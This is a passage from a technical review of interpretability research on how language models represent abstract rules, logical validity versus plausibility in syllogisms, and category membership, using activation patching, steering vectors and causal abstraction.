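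In Llama 3.1 70B, the researchers found the same order of stages for letter-string analogies and for antonyms and synonyms, but the individual heads differed more. Across all heads, the symbolic induction scores for ABA and ABB correlated at 0.54, while those for antonyms and synonyms correlated at −0.63. Heads that matter for one of these word relations therefore tend not to matter for the other. This looks more like several specialised mechanisms that follow similar stages than one general mechanism for rules.

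On letter strings with the normal alphabet and two examples, Llama 3.1 70B got 99.2% of "next" items and 82.0% of "previous" items right. This supports the view that its poor score on the normal alphabet in the study of shuffled alphabets was largely due to the prompts. The effects in the MLP layers came mainly after the retrieval heads, which suggests that the model first retrieves the letter and then moves along the alphabet from it.

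### How close does this come to explaining failure?

Yang and colleagues mainly studied how models succeed, and they report only one analysis of natural errors. When Llama 3.1 70B answered wrongly, the RSA score for variables fell from 0.52 to 0.47 in the abstraction heads and from 0.63 to 0.49 in the symbolic induction heads. The fall was larger at this second stage, as we would expect if the model often recognises the pattern in the examples but predicts the wrong variable for the new triple. However, some tokens might be harder to process and so cause both the lower score and the error.

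Wessel came closer by repairing errors. With one example, Gemma 2 2B got 17% of ABA items right. Wessel replaced the outputs of the relevant attention heads with their outputs from a run with ten examples, and did the same in two other models. The table shows the percentage of ABA items each model got right with one example.

| Heads patched | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
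| None | 16.5 | 59.5 | 27.0 |
| Random other heads | 9.0 | 66.5 | 30.0 |
| Symbol abstraction | 19.5 | 82.0 | 57.0 |
| Symbolic induction | 70.5 | 83.0 | 82.5 |
| Symbolic induction, from a prompt with different tokens | 54.0 | 83.0 | 56.0 |
| Retrieval | 67.0 | 84.5 | 86.0 |
| All three types | 87.5 | 94.5 | 95.5 |

Most of these patches came from prompts with the same answer, so they may have supplied the answer rather than the rule. Wessel argues that copying the answer would have brought Gemma to 99%, its normal accuracy with ten examples. This argument is weak because patching a few heads might copy the answer imperfectly. The patches from prompts with different tokens are better evidence, since those prompts do not contain the answer. In Llama, these patches repaired as many errors as the matched patches did. They repaired about two-thirds as many in Gemma and about half as many in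 Qwen.

These models therefore fail with one example partly because their signal for the rule is too weak, although the later heads could already use a stronger one. Mostly the same heads rank highest with one example and with ten, but in Gemma their effects are up to eight times as large with ten. The patched signal can set the rule even when the prompt contains no examples. Given only two tokens, Gemma repeated the first in 56% of cases after a patch from ABA prompts and the second in 73% after a patch from ABB prompts.

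This explains one kind of failure in three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Llama 3.1 70B makes errors after two examples, but nobody has repaired them in a similar way, and it is unclear whether they have the same cause.

### When does the mechanism emerge in training?

A model could also fail because it never learned a rule that works for every token. Li and Webb (2026) studied this in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* by training small networks from scratch. Webb also co-authored the original study. Their standard network had the same design as the smallest GPT-2 model, and each prompt had one example and an unfinished triple.

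To test for a token-independent variable, they averaged the activations at the example's third item over many ABA prompts and over many ABB prompts made from the same tokens. In a new ABA prompt, they then swapped one average for the other at every layer $\ell$:

$$h_\ell \leftarrow h_\ell - \bar{h}_\ell^{\,\text{ABA}} + \bar{h}_\ell^{\,\text{ABB}}$$

The flip rate is the share of prompts for which the model then gives the other rule's answer. Li and Webb varied the diversity of the training data in four ways.

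| What they varied | Less diverse | Flip rate | More diverse | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of different training prompts | 200 | Near 0% | 100,000 | 100% |
| Share of tokens that only ever appear as A or only as B | 100% | Near 0% | 0% | 98% |
| Vocabulary | 100 tokens | 5% | 500 or more tokens | Close to 100% |
| Number of rules, with 100 tokens | 2 | 5% | 10 | 95% |

With 200 training prompts, the network failed on new ones. The other networks with low flip rates did well on new prompts of the kind they were trained on, but they had found a shortcut based on which tokens tend to appear in which positions.

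Reversing the tokens' roles showed that one network relied on the shortcut. In its training, half of a 100-token vocabulary appeared only as A and the other half only as B. The network scored near the maximum on prompts that kept these roles but failed when they were reversed. Networks with a larger vocabulary passed the reversed test even when every token had only one role in training.

The shortcut did not always last. With a vocabulary of 50 tokens, the flip rate was 0% when the standard network first became accurate, but it rose sharply after about 6.5 times as much training. A much smaller network, with two layers and two heads per layer, already had a flip rate of 96% when it became accurate, perhaps because it had too little capacity for the shortcut. *Emergence of symbolic abstraction heads for in-context learning in large language models* (2025) likewise reports that two layers are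 enough to learn an abstract template.

Changes to the architecture mattered much less. Even a network of only MLP layers, with no attention, reached a flip rate of 100% in all five runs, though it took about twice as long as the transformer to become accurate. The design of the GPT-2 models is therefore unlikely to be the reason they lack abstraction heads. The same design forms such heads when trained on sufficiently varied triples.

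The results suggest that a model can be highly accurate on familiar material yet fail to apply a rule to new tokens because it depends on particular tokens. A large language model might have this problem with tokens that nearly always play one role in ordinary text. Li and Webb did not test this. Their reversed-role test used only tokens from the training vocabulary, so it tested familiar tokens in new roles rather than unfamiliar tokens.

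The networks also reproduced only the first stage of the mechanism, forming abstraction heads but no symbolic induction or retrieval heads. Instead, the activation at the last token rotated gradually across layers until it represented the correct item in the directions that determine the output. The flip rate also has a limitation, because the vectors added at successive layers accumulate in the residual stream, and the total change may be larger than any that ordinary prompts produce.

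### In what sense is the mechanism symbolic?

Yang and colleagues call the mechanism symbolic because it has two properties, invariance and indirection. Invariance means that a variable has the same representation whatever value it takes, so A is represented the same way for "iac" and "ptest". Indirection means that a variable refers to content stored elsewhere, as a pointer does in a computer program. The model first predicts A, then uses A to find "ks".

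The evidence for indirection is good. The queries of the retrieval heads resemble variables much more than tokens (RSA scores of 0.57 and 0.06), while their values resemble tokens much more than variables (0.55 and 0.07). Invariance is less complete. Wessel's patches from prompts with different tokens showed that part of the signal for the rule in Gemma and Qwen depended on the tokens.

A sceptic could accept all of this and still deny that the model manipulates symbols. Only order distinguishes "ks" from "ixe" in an unfinished triple, so in this task "predict A and find its value" is the same procedure as "copy whatever is in first place". Yang and colleagues used longer rules, such as AABA and ABCB, to separate position from variable in the queries and keys of the symbolic induction heads. The queries and keys matched position within the triple or longer pattern (0.63 and 0.73) better than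 they matched the preceding variable (0.33 and 0.29).

The same objection applies to a high flip rate. To tell the two rules apart, a network needs to store only whether the third item repeats the first. Any network that stores this fact along one direction and uses it to choose between two tokens would have a high flip rate. Many people would expect more of a symbol, such as the ability to combine with other symbols in new structures.

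Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, including Webb, make a more general sceptical argument in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025). They distinguish the problem a system solves from the procedure it uses to solve it. Logic or grammar may describe the problem exactly even if the network only approximates the solution with a procedure that is not symbolic. They add that the circuits researchers find are often brittle. For example, one that identifies the indirect object of a sentence breaks when the syntax changes slightly. They leave open whether networks implement symbolic systems.

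Another of the authors, McCoy, has since published evidence for symbolic structure in a wider range of tasks. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, address the step that Yang and colleagues assumed, which is how a network records that "ks" is the A and "ixe" the B. Adding a vector for each token is not enough, because "ks ixe" and "ixe ks" would have the same sum. McCoy and colleagues propose that networks combine a vector $f_i$ for each item with a vector $r_i$ for its role:

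$$E = W\Big(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\Big) + b$$

The symbol $\otimes$ means multiplying every number in one vector by every number in the other, which gives a matrix, while $W$ and $b$ convert the summed matrix into an ordinary activation. For example, let "ks" and role A both be (1, 0), and "ixe" and role B both be (0, 1). The sums for the two orders are then

$$\text{ks ixe}: \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \text{ixe ks}: \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

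and the network can tell them apart.

McCoy and colleagues fitted this equation to the activations of seven language models. When they replaced the activations with the equation's output, the models' behaviour changed little. They studied one model, GPT-OSS-20B, in detail on arithmetic, logic, code and language. By editing the roles, they could make a network treat "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" as "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". The equation also worked for words in roles they had not filled during fitting, such as "scientist" as the subject of a sentence.

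This is harder for the sceptic to dismiss than the results on repetition rules, because it shows items and roles combining in new ways. *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (2025) reports that a transformer can learn to track variables in simple programs by using its residual stream as an addressable memory. The sceptic can still deny that the processing is exact. A system that followed a rule purely by manipulating symbols would be equally accurate whatever the symbols stood for. Yang and colleagues suggest that the token information left in their "variables" might help explain why language models' reasoning depends on an argument's content as well as its form.

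## Syllogisms: logical validity confused with plausibility

Logic directly tests whether a model's reasoning depends on content. A syllogism is an argument with two premises and a conclusion, each of which relates two categories, as in "All labradors are dogs". It is valid if the conclusion must be true whenever the premises are true. Validity depends only on the argument's form, so an argument can be valid even if all its statements are false. An argument is plausible, as the term is used here, if its conclusion is true in the real world.

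An argument can be valid, plausible, both or neither. These examples come from Bertolazzi and colleagues. Validity here assumes that every category has at least one member.

| | Plausible conclusion | Implausible conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | All labradors are canines. All labradors are dogs. Therefore, some dogs are canines. | All canines are cats. All canines are dogs. Therefore, some dogs are cats. |
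| Invalid | No dogs are cats. No canines are cats. Therefore, some dogs are canines. | All dogs are labradors. Some labradors are not canines. Therefore, no dogs are canines. |

People tend to accept an invalid argument if they believe its conclusion and to reject a valid one if they do not. Psychologists call this a content effect, or belief bias, and Evans, Barston and Pollard documented it for syllogisms in 1983. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022) compared people and models on three tasks. Both showed a small effect on the easiest task, where they made few mistakes, and a substantial effect on syllogisms and a harder logic puzzle.

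### How large is the effect?

Bertolazzi and colleagues released their study in October 2025 and revised it in January 2026. They used all 64 possible pairs of premise types, 27 of which allow a valid conclusion. They filled each pair with ten sets of nested categories (such as labradors, dogs and canines), once with a plausible conclusion and once with an implausible one, for a total of 1,280 syllogisms. The study tested ten open-weight models from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Each model either answered "valid" or "invalid" immediately or wrote out its reasoning first (chain of thought).

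They define the content effect as

$$\text{CE} = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big[\big(A_{\text{valid}}^{+} - A_{\text{valid}}^{-}\big) + \big(A_{\text{invalid}}^{-} - A_{\text{invalid}}^{+}\big)\Big]$$

where $A$ is accuracy, $+$ marks plausible conclusions and $-$ marks implausible ones. Without chain of thought, Qwen2.5-32B got 100.00% of the valid arguments right when the conclusion was plausible and 60.92% when it was not. For invalid arguments, it got 98.04% right when the conclusion was implausible and 67.50% when it was plausible. The two differences are 0.3908 and 0.3054, so the content effect is 0.348.

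In other words, a plausible conclusion made the model about 35 percentage points more likely to answer "valid". A score of 0 would mean that plausibility makes no difference, and a score of 1 would mean that it decides every answer. A tendency to answer "valid" does not raise the score if it is equally strong for plausible and implausible conclusions.

Without chain of thought, the content effect ranged from 0.063 in Qwen3-32B to 0.418 in Qwen2.5-7B. With chain of thought, it ranged from −0.006 to 0.147. Only Qwen3-32B did not improve, scoring 0.063 without chain of thought and 0.064 with it.

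### Do validity and plausibility share a direction?

Bertolazzi and colleagues suspected that the models represent validity and plausibility in similar ways, and built a difference-in-means vector for each. The validity vector is the mean activation for arguments the model called valid minus the mean for those it called invalid, taken at the last token before the answer. For the plausibility vector, they showed the model 1,056 conclusions without the premises, asked whether each was true, and subtracted the mean activation for "false" from the mean for "true".

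They first checked that each vector controls the judgment it came from. They added the vector when the model's original answer was negative and subtracted it when the answer was positive. This changed almost no answers in early layers but reversed nearly all of them in late layers.

In Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-14B, the average cosine similarity between the validity and plausibility vectors was 0.53 to 0.64, with and without chain of thought. This is an angle of 50 to 58 degrees, whereas unrelated vectors in a space with this many dimensions would be almost perpendicular. Bertolazzi and colleagues also built two control vectors, one from judging whether a request is harmless and the other from judging which of two categories contains the other, using the same ten sets of categories. The control vectors' cosine similarities with the validity vector were between −0.17 and 0.13, so two-answer tasks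 or a shared vocabulary alone do not explain the high similarity between validity and plausibility.

Sorting arguments by the model's own answers may confound validity with plausibility, because a biased model produces unbalanced groups. We calculated from the test results that 67% of the arguments Qwen2.5-32B called valid had plausible conclusions, compared with 38% of those it called invalid. The validity vector would therefore partly reflect plausibility even if the model represented the two properties separately. But with chain of thought, the shares were 53% and 49% and the vectors were still similar, so this imbalance cannot be the main reason for their similarity.

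### From similar vectors to wrong answers

Bertolazzi and colleagues connect the overlap to the models' errors in three ways. One is a regression across models. They tested ten models with three wordings of the prompt, with and without chain of thought, and left out three cases in which a model skipped the reasoning. Across the remaining 57 combinations, the fitted relationship was

$$\text{CE} \approx -0.260 + 0.557\,s + 0.188\,z$$

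where $s$ is the cosine similarity of the two vectors and $z$ is 1 without chain of thought and 0 with it. The slope for similarity is statistically significant (p = 0.017), but its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.10 to 1.01. The confound matters more here, because a stronger content effect makes the groups more unbalanced, which could push the vectors closer together. The correlation might therefore arise partly because biased answers produce similar vectors, rather than the other way round. Building the vectors from equal numbers of plausible and implausible arguments in each group would remove this problem.

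Steering with the plausibility vector also changed the models' judgments of validity. In nine of the ten models, there was at least one layer where this reversed more than 75% of the answers. In Qwen3-4B, it reversed about half. Steering with the validity vector also changed judgments of whether a statement is true. The vectors were kept at their original length, so the result does not depend on an extreme intervention.

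This shows that later layers respond similarly to the two vectors, but it adds less to the evidence from the cosines than it might seem to, because if two vectors have a cosine of 0.6, adding one also moves the activation along the other by 60% of the added vector's length. The experiment also doesn't show whether the model uses this route in ordinary arguments. One could check this by measuring whether an argument's activation lies further along the plausibility vector when its conclusion is true.

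Finally, Bertolazzi and colleagues tried to correct the bias. They subtracted the average activation across all the plausibility prompts from the average across all the validity prompts, then added 1.5 times the difference to the model's activations while it judged validity. At layer 43 of Qwen2.5-32B, this reduced the content effect from 0.348 to 0.072, but accuracy rose only from 81.62% to 82.21%. We used these figures to calculate accuracy separately for arguments where logic and plausibility agree and for those where they conflict.

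| Qwen2.5-32B | Accuracy, same answer | Accuracy, conflict | Content effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate answer | 99.0% | 64.2% | 0.348 |
| Immediate answer with correction vector | 85.8% | 78.6% | 0.072 |
| Chain of thought | 99.3% | 89.9% | 0.095 |

The correction vector fixed many errors on conflicting arguments but introduced almost as many on the easy ones, so it removed most of the bias without making the model much better at logic. Chain of thought improved accuracy on conflicting arguments more than the vector did, and it did not reduce accuracy on the easy ones. The figure of 0.072 is a best case, because the researchers chose the vector's strength and layer based on the results.

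In Qwen3-14B, the correction reduced the content effect from 0.213 to 0.043. The reported accuracy after steering, 96.70%, may be a copying error, because it is the same as the model's chain-of-thought accuracy in another table.

It is unclear why the correction works, but the added vector may act like the task vectors for word relations, strengthening the signal that the task is to judge the argument rather than the truth of a statement. If so, the model makes some of its errors because it partly performs the wrong task. The vector cannot subtract the plausibility of a particular conclusion, because it is the same for every argument.

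### Why does chain of thought help if the vectors stay similar?

Chain of thought significantly reduced the content effect across the ten models (p < 0.01), but it did not significantly change the similarity of the vectors (p = 0.625). This similarity therefore cannot explain the errors on its own.

It could still be part of the explanation if plausibility matters mainly when the model is unsure about the logic. Suppose the model answers "valid" when this score is positive:

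$$\text{score} = e + c\,b$$

Here $e$ is the model's evidence about validity (positive if the argument seems valid), $b$ is 1 for a plausible conclusion and −1 for an implausible one, and $c$ is the cosine between the two directions. Suppose $c = 0.6$ and a valid argument has an implausible conclusion. If the evidence is weak, with $e = 0.5$, the score is −0.1 and the model wrongly answers "invalid". If written reasoning raises $e$ to 2, the score is 1.4 and the model answers correctly, although the angle between the directions has not changed.

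The activations fit this picture. Bertolazzi and colleagues plotted them in three dimensions and found that, without chain of thought, many lay close to the boundary between "valid" and "invalid". With chain of thought, they formed tighter groups further from the boundary. The finding that content effects are small on easy tasks also fits.

A simpler possibility is that, after writing out its reasoning, the model only has to repeat a verdict already in the text. It would then have decided before the last token, and we could learn little about the decision from the angle between the vectors there. Bertolazzi and colleagues recorded activations only at that token, and they suggest studying the whole written reasoning next.

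The benefit of chain of thought also evidently depends on the model, the prompts and the choice of syllogisms. In *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Maraia, Valentino and colleagues (2026) multiplied accuracy by one minus the size of the content effect, so that an unbiased and perfectly accurate model scores 100. On English syllogisms, chain of thought raised the score of all six models they tested, but Mistral 7B only went from 30.2 to 34.3. Bertolazzi and colleagues tested three of the same models. We converted their chain-of-thought results to this scale and got about 77 for Qwen2.5-7B, about 94 for Gemma 3 12B and at least 95 for Qwen3-14B, compared with 81.7, 86.8 and 83.1 in the study by Maraia and colleagues.

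### Does the shared direction mean "yes"?

The overlap between the validity and plausibility vectors might represent something like "answer yes" rather than confusion between the two concepts. "Valid" and "true" are both favourable verdicts, and the vectors come from late layers, where the model is preparing its answer. The control tasks do not rule this out, because they use answers like "harmless" or the name of a category relation, not a plain "yes".

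Jang, Lee and colleagues tested for this kind of mixture in *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (2026). They asked models whether one statement follows from another and built a difference-in-means vector from the final layer. They then reversed the question, so that "yes" meant the statement does not follow, and checked whether the vector still separated the two kinds of example. Their score was the probability that a random example of entailment lies further along the vector than a random example without it, so 0.5 is chance.

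The vector scored 0.504 under the reversed question. A vector that represented only entailment should have kept working, and one that represented only "yes" should have fallen well below 0.5 if the models followed the new instruction. The vector therefore seems to represent a mixture of the two. Jang and colleagues then compared activations for the same input under different instructions, found the few directions that changed, and removed them from the vector. This raised the score to 0.827, so the activations still contained the entailment judgment.

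The mixture appears late in the model. When Jang and colleagues asked whether a proposed answer was correct, a vector from halfway through the layers scored 0.786 on the ordinary question and 0.783 on the reversed one. A vector from nine-tenths of the way through scored 0.813 and 0.632. In Qwen2.5-32B, the main model in the syllogism study, the score on the reversed question was 0.42.

These experiments used everyday statements and factual questions, not formal syllogisms, so they do not show how much of the overlap between the validity and plausibility vectors comes from both encoding the answer "yes". One test would be to ask the model whether each argument is invalid, rebuild the validity vector from those answers, and measure its cosine with the plausibility vector again. If the overlap comes from "yes", the cosine should fall sharply or become negative.

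Even then, the overlap could contribute to the errors. A model might form separate judgments of validity and plausibility, but each could make it more likely to answer "yes". It would make the same mistakes as a model that confuses the two concepts, but fixing them would require changing how it turns judgments into answers rather than how it represents logic.

### Steering with correct and biased answers

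In *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, Valentino, Kim and colleagues (2025) built their vector by taking the model's average activations for arguments it judged correctly and subtracting the average for those it judged incorrectly. They tested eight Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 1 to 9 billion parameters on 2,400 syllogisms. If the vector represented unbiased reasoning, adding it should improve the models' judgments and subtracting it should make them worse.

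Llama 3.2 1B improved most, from 58.2% to 73.6% accuracy, when Valentino and colleagues subtracted the vector. Qwen2.5 7B also did best with subtraction, but neither adding nor subtracting the vector improved two models with 3 billion parameters. In general, subtracting the vector raised accuracy on valid arguments, and adding it raised accuracy on invalid ones. Adding the vector therefore seems mainly to make a model more likely to answer "invalid".

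Their measure of the content effect overstates how useful such a control is, because it averages the accuracy gap between plausible and implausible arguments with the gap between valid and invalid ones. Suppose a model gets 90% of valid arguments and 60% of invalid ones right, whether or not the conclusion is plausible. It has no content effect by the definition of Bertolazzi and colleagues, but it scores 15 percentage points on this measure. Steering could reduce that score just by making the model say "valid" less often.

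For the models that did not respond, Valentino and colleagues chose the steering direction separately for each argument. They compared the argument's activation with those of labelled training arguments, then steered towards "valid" or "invalid" according to the majority label among the most similar ones. This raised Llama 3.2 3B from 77.8% to 92.6%. The method is in effect a classifier that overrides the model's answer. The improvement is good evidence that the activations contain information about validity that the model fails to use, but it does not show why.

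Maraia and colleagues steered the model towards activations from abstract versions of the arguments, in which letters replace the nouns ("All X need Y"). For each steered layer, they trained a small network to predict an abstract syllogism's activation from an ordinary syllogism's, then blended the prediction into the model's activations. The average score on their scale rose from 58.1 to 97.0 in English. Networks trained only on English also raised it from 47.8 to 85.6 in six other widely used languages, including Chinese and Russian, so what they learned is fairly independent of language.

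However, the steered models were 4% to 17% more accurate than the same models were on the abstract syllogisms. Moving an activation towards its abstract counterpart should not make a model more accurate than it already is on abstract syllogisms. The small networks probably do some of the classification, since Maraia and colleagues used validity labels to choose the networks' training targets. The 2,780 English examples also had only 24 logical forms, so the test forms almost certainly appeared in the training data.

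### Where might the confusion come from?

Bertolazzi and colleagues suggest that models confuse validity with plausibility because of their training data. Most valid arguments that people write down have true premises, and therefore true conclusions. A model trained on few valid arguments with false conclusions has few examples from which to learn the difference. This is a conjecture, as they did not examine any training data.

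The conjecture is plausible because Li and Webb's small networks learned a similar shortcut for repetition rules when certain tokens always appeared in the same role. A similar experiment could test it by training small models on arguments, varying how often the valid ones have false conclusions, and measuring the content effect and the angle between the vectors. If the conjecture is right, both should change with the training data.

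The interference might also begin before the late layers that these vectors describe. *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models* (2024) traced how models complete the simplest valid syllogism, "All A are B, all B are C, therefore all A are C". Early layers favour repeating B from the first premise, and later attention heads suppress B so that the model can answer C. In larger models, the heads' contributions became more complex, which the study attributes to growing interference from world knowledge. If that is correct, knowledge about dogs and cats affects how the model works out the conclusion, and separating validity from plausibility just before the answer would come too late to fix every error.

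## Equality and category membership: searching for the subspace that carries a variable

The validity and plausibility vectors came from sorting prompts into two classes and comparing their average activations. A stricter way to make a mapping is to start with an algorithm the model might follow. The researcher writes down its steps, names each intermediate result, and works out how changing one of those results should change the answer. The mapping succeeds only if changing some part of the activations changes the model's answers in the same way.

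### An algorithm with named variables

In the hierarchical equality task, the input is two pairs of objects. The answer is "true" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither, so (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) are true and (A, B, C, C) is false. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes the task as a classic test of whether infants and animals can compare relations as well as objects. People and chimpanzees succeed at it, but other primates have not shown that they can.

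An obvious algorithm for four objects $w$, $x$, $y$ and $z$ has two intermediate variables:

$$L = (w = x), \qquad R = (y = z), \qquad \text{answer} = (L = R)$$

An interchange intervention runs the algorithm on one input, the base, but replaces a variable with the value it has for another input, the source. Here is a swap of $L$:

| | $L$: first pair same? | $R$: second pair same? | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
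| Base (A, B, C, C) | No | Yes | False |
| Source (D, D, E, F) | Yes | No | False |
| Base, with $L$ from the source | Yes | Yes | True |

The researcher then makes the same swap in a neural network by patching part of the source activation into the base run. If the network now outputs "true", that part behaves like $L$ for these two inputs. The patch cannot have just copied the source's answer, because both original answers are "false". Interchange accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. If they do so for every possible swap, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, a simpler model that correctly predicts the effects of changing the network.

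### How does the search work?

It is not obvious which part of an activation to swap, because a variable may be spread over many neurons. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show the problem in a tiny network that checks whether two inputs are both 1. It has two neurons:

$$h_1 = 0.94\,x_1 - 0.34\,x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.34\,x_1 + 0.94\,x_2$$

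The network outputs "true" if $h_1 + h_2$ is above 1.8. For the base input (0, 1) the activation is (−0.34, 0.94), and for the source input (1, 1) it is (0.60, 1.28). Replacing the base's first input with the source's should change the output to "true". But replacing the first neuron's activation with its source value gives (0.60, 0.94), which adds up to 1.54, so the network still outputs "false".

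The swap works along the direction $v = (0.94, 0.34)$, because an activation's position along $v$ equals the first input. To replace the base's position with the source's, we compute

$$h' = h_{\text{base}} + \big[(h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}}) \cdot v\big]\,v$$

This gives (0.60, 1.28), which adds up to 1.88, and the network answers "true".

In a larger network, nobody knows the right direction in advance, so distributed alignment search finds it by training. It keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts a rotation of the activation space until swapping the chosen coordinates has the effects the algorithm requires. A variable can have one coordinate or several, which together form a subspace.

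Geiger and colleagues trained a network with three layers of 16 neurons until it did the equality task perfectly. They then searched for the variables of three algorithms, using eight dimensions for each variable. Guessing would score about 50%.

| Variables in the algorithm | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $L$ and $R$ | 100% | 57% | 50% |
| $L$ only | 90% | 56% | 50% |
| Identity of the first object | 52% | 53% | 51% |

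These scores are the best of three runs, measured on the pairs used in the search. When the researchers swapped groups of neurons without a rotation, the best score for $L$ and $R$ in layer 1 was 73%.

They also searched within the $L$ subspace for the identity of the first object, and this second search scored 51%. The subspace therefore seems to carry the relation but not the objects, much as the variables for repetition rules do not depend on the tokens.

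The same check gave the opposite result for BERT, an early language model. Geiger and colleagues used a version fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs by one word, such as "sitars" in one and "instruments" in the other. The algorithm they compared it with had one variable for negation and another for whether the first word entails the second, as "dog" entails "mammal". The search found a perfect match in layer 9, but a second search split the entailment subspace into parts representing the identity of each word, with 97–98% accuracy. The subspace that seemed to represent category membership therefore held the identities of the two words, from which later layers could work out the relation.

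### When does a mapping explain something?

Geiger, Harding and Icard use a deliberately weak definition of what it means to implement an algorithm. A network implements one if the swaps work after some redescription of its activations, such as a rotation. A circuit for the equality task could compute $L$, whether the first pair is the same, and then compute the final answer directly, without computing $R$ separately. But $L$ and the answer together determine $R$, so a suitable redescription makes the circuit match the algorithm. Many people would deny that such a circuit really implements the algorithm.

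In Geiger, Harding and Icard's view, such a mapping is genuine but may not explain much. It lets a researcher control the system in the algorithm's terms, but a good explanation should also predict what the system will do in new cases. Suppose a child solves the task when the first pair are shapes and the second pair are faces, and we say that the child computes $L$ and $R$. Then the child should also succeed when arrows replace the faces, provided they can tell up from down. If they fail, the state we called $R$ represents, at best, sameness within a limited domain.

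Some evidence suggests that mappings can predict behaviour in language models. In a 2025 study by Huang and colleagues, locating a model's variables helped predict its answers to variants of a task. Roughly, the models answered correctly when they had matched the new input to an algorithm they already used.

On this account, an internal state represents a property only if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information, and the state can be wrong. If two different objects put a network into the state that normally means "same", and the network answers wrongly as a result, the state misrepresents the pair and helps explain the error.

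Whether the state is mistaken depends on which algorithm we choose. A more complicated one, with an exception for that pair, would fit the network perfectly and contain no misrepresentation. To call the state mistaken, we have to prefer the simpler algorithm even though it fits less well. Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest this preference can be justified if simpler algorithms better predict new behaviour.

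### Do robins inherit the properties of birds?

When people learn that birds have a property, they can infer that robins probably have it too. Psychologists call this inference property inheritance, and they disagree about how people make it. People may look up whether a robin is a kind of bird, or they may judge how similar robins and birds are. In 1998 Steven Sloman found that people extend a property from birds to robins more readily than to penguins, even though they agree that both are birds.

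Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2025), in *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, studied the same question in four open-weight chat models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. In a typical prompt, they stated that birds are daxable and asked whether robins are too. "Daxable" is an invented word, so the models could not rely on facts about the property.

The study paired 44 categories with their members and with an equal number of non-members, 4,032 pairs in total. Half of the non-members were those most similar to the category, and half were those least similar. The researchers made two sets of pairs, one using a similarity measure based on the contexts in which words appear in text, and the other using a measure based on people's choices of the odd one out among three objects. By the second measure, a bee (0.92) is more similar to the category "bird"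 than a penguin is (0.82).

The models judged 79–90% of the pairs correctly. They also did fairly well when the question switched to a different property. When the prompt said that birds are daxable and asked whether robins "have feps", they favoured "no" 83–98% of the time.

Similarity also affected the answers. The probability of "yes" correlated with human-judged similarity at 0.59–0.68 and with text-based similarity at 0.26–0.42. These correlations partly reflect category membership, because members are usually more similar to their category than non-members are. The better evidence is that the models gave "yes" a higher average probability when the nouns were similar, whether or not the second noun belonged to the category.

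Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that similarity explains many of the false positives and false negatives. Extending a property from birds to bees would be a false positive, and denying it to penguins would be a false negative. But category membership mattered more than similarity. The average probability of "yes" was mostly above 50% for members, even dissimilar ones. For similar non-members, it rarely exceeded 50% except in Llama 3 8B.

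### A subspace for "B is a kind of A"

Rodriguez and colleagues then looked for the variable behind these answers. Their algorithm answers "yes" if A has the property and B is a kind of A. Suppose the base prompt asks about birds (A) and orchids (B), and the source prompt asks about birds and robins. Replacing the base prompt's value for "B is a kind of A" with the source prompt's value should change the answer from "no" to "yes".

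They used a version of the search from *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) that also learns how many dimensions to swap. They trained it on 3,000 prompts and tested it on the rest. It worked best around the last token of the second noun, at about layer 10 in Mistral 7B and layers 10 to 20 in Gemma 2 9B. As a control, they repeated the search with the unrelated words "chart" and "view" in place of "yes" and "no". The scores were always lower, so the search was not succeeding just because it could force any output.

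This is a weaker test than the swap in the equality task. In every prompt A has the property, so the algorithm's answer after a swap is always the same as the source's answer. A subspace that carried only "yes" or "no" would also pass. That is less likely here because the swap happens at the second noun, before the model has read the end of the question. A stricter test would swap into prompts that ask about a different property, where the answer should stay "no" whatever the variable's value.

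To see whether the subspace also carries similarity, the researchers tested it only on misleading pairs, meaning dissimilar members and similar non-members. The table shows each model's best interchange accuracy, using human-judged similarity, beside its ordinary accuracy on the task.

| Model | Model's own accuracy, all pairs | Swaps, all kinds of pair | Swaps, misleading pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
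| Gemma 2 2B | 79% | 80% | 63% |
| Mistral 7B | 80% | 83% | 65% |
| Llama 3 8B | 79% | 80% | 63% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 85% | 85% | 67% |

The fall was smaller with text-based similarity, from 86–90% to 81–85%. In another experiment, the researchers trained the search only on similar members and dissimilar non-members, so either membership or similarity could explain the answers. In all four models, the resulting subspaces did much worse on misleading pairs, which means the subspaces had relied heavily on similarity. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that the models' representations of category membership and similarity are "fundamentally entangled".

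The drop on misleading pairs could come from the model's own errors. In the table, the swaps succeed about as often as the models answer correctly without any intervention. If a model treats a bee as a kind of bird, a subspace that faithfully carries its judgement will carry that mistake into the base prompt, and the swap will count as a failure. The subspace would then represent membership but sometimes misrepresent it, which is the kind of state that Geiger, Harding and Icard say can explain a wrong answer. One could test this by swapping in the subspace from source prompts that the model answers wrongly and checking whether the wrong answer transfers.

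The result also does not rule out a representation of membership elsewhere in the activations that is less mixed with similarity. Similarity helps to predict membership even in the mixed training set, so training somewhat favors subspaces that include it. Training only on misleading pairs would remove that bias. If the search then found a subspace that also worked on ordinary pairs, membership and similarity would be separable.

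### Can any network be matched to any algorithm?

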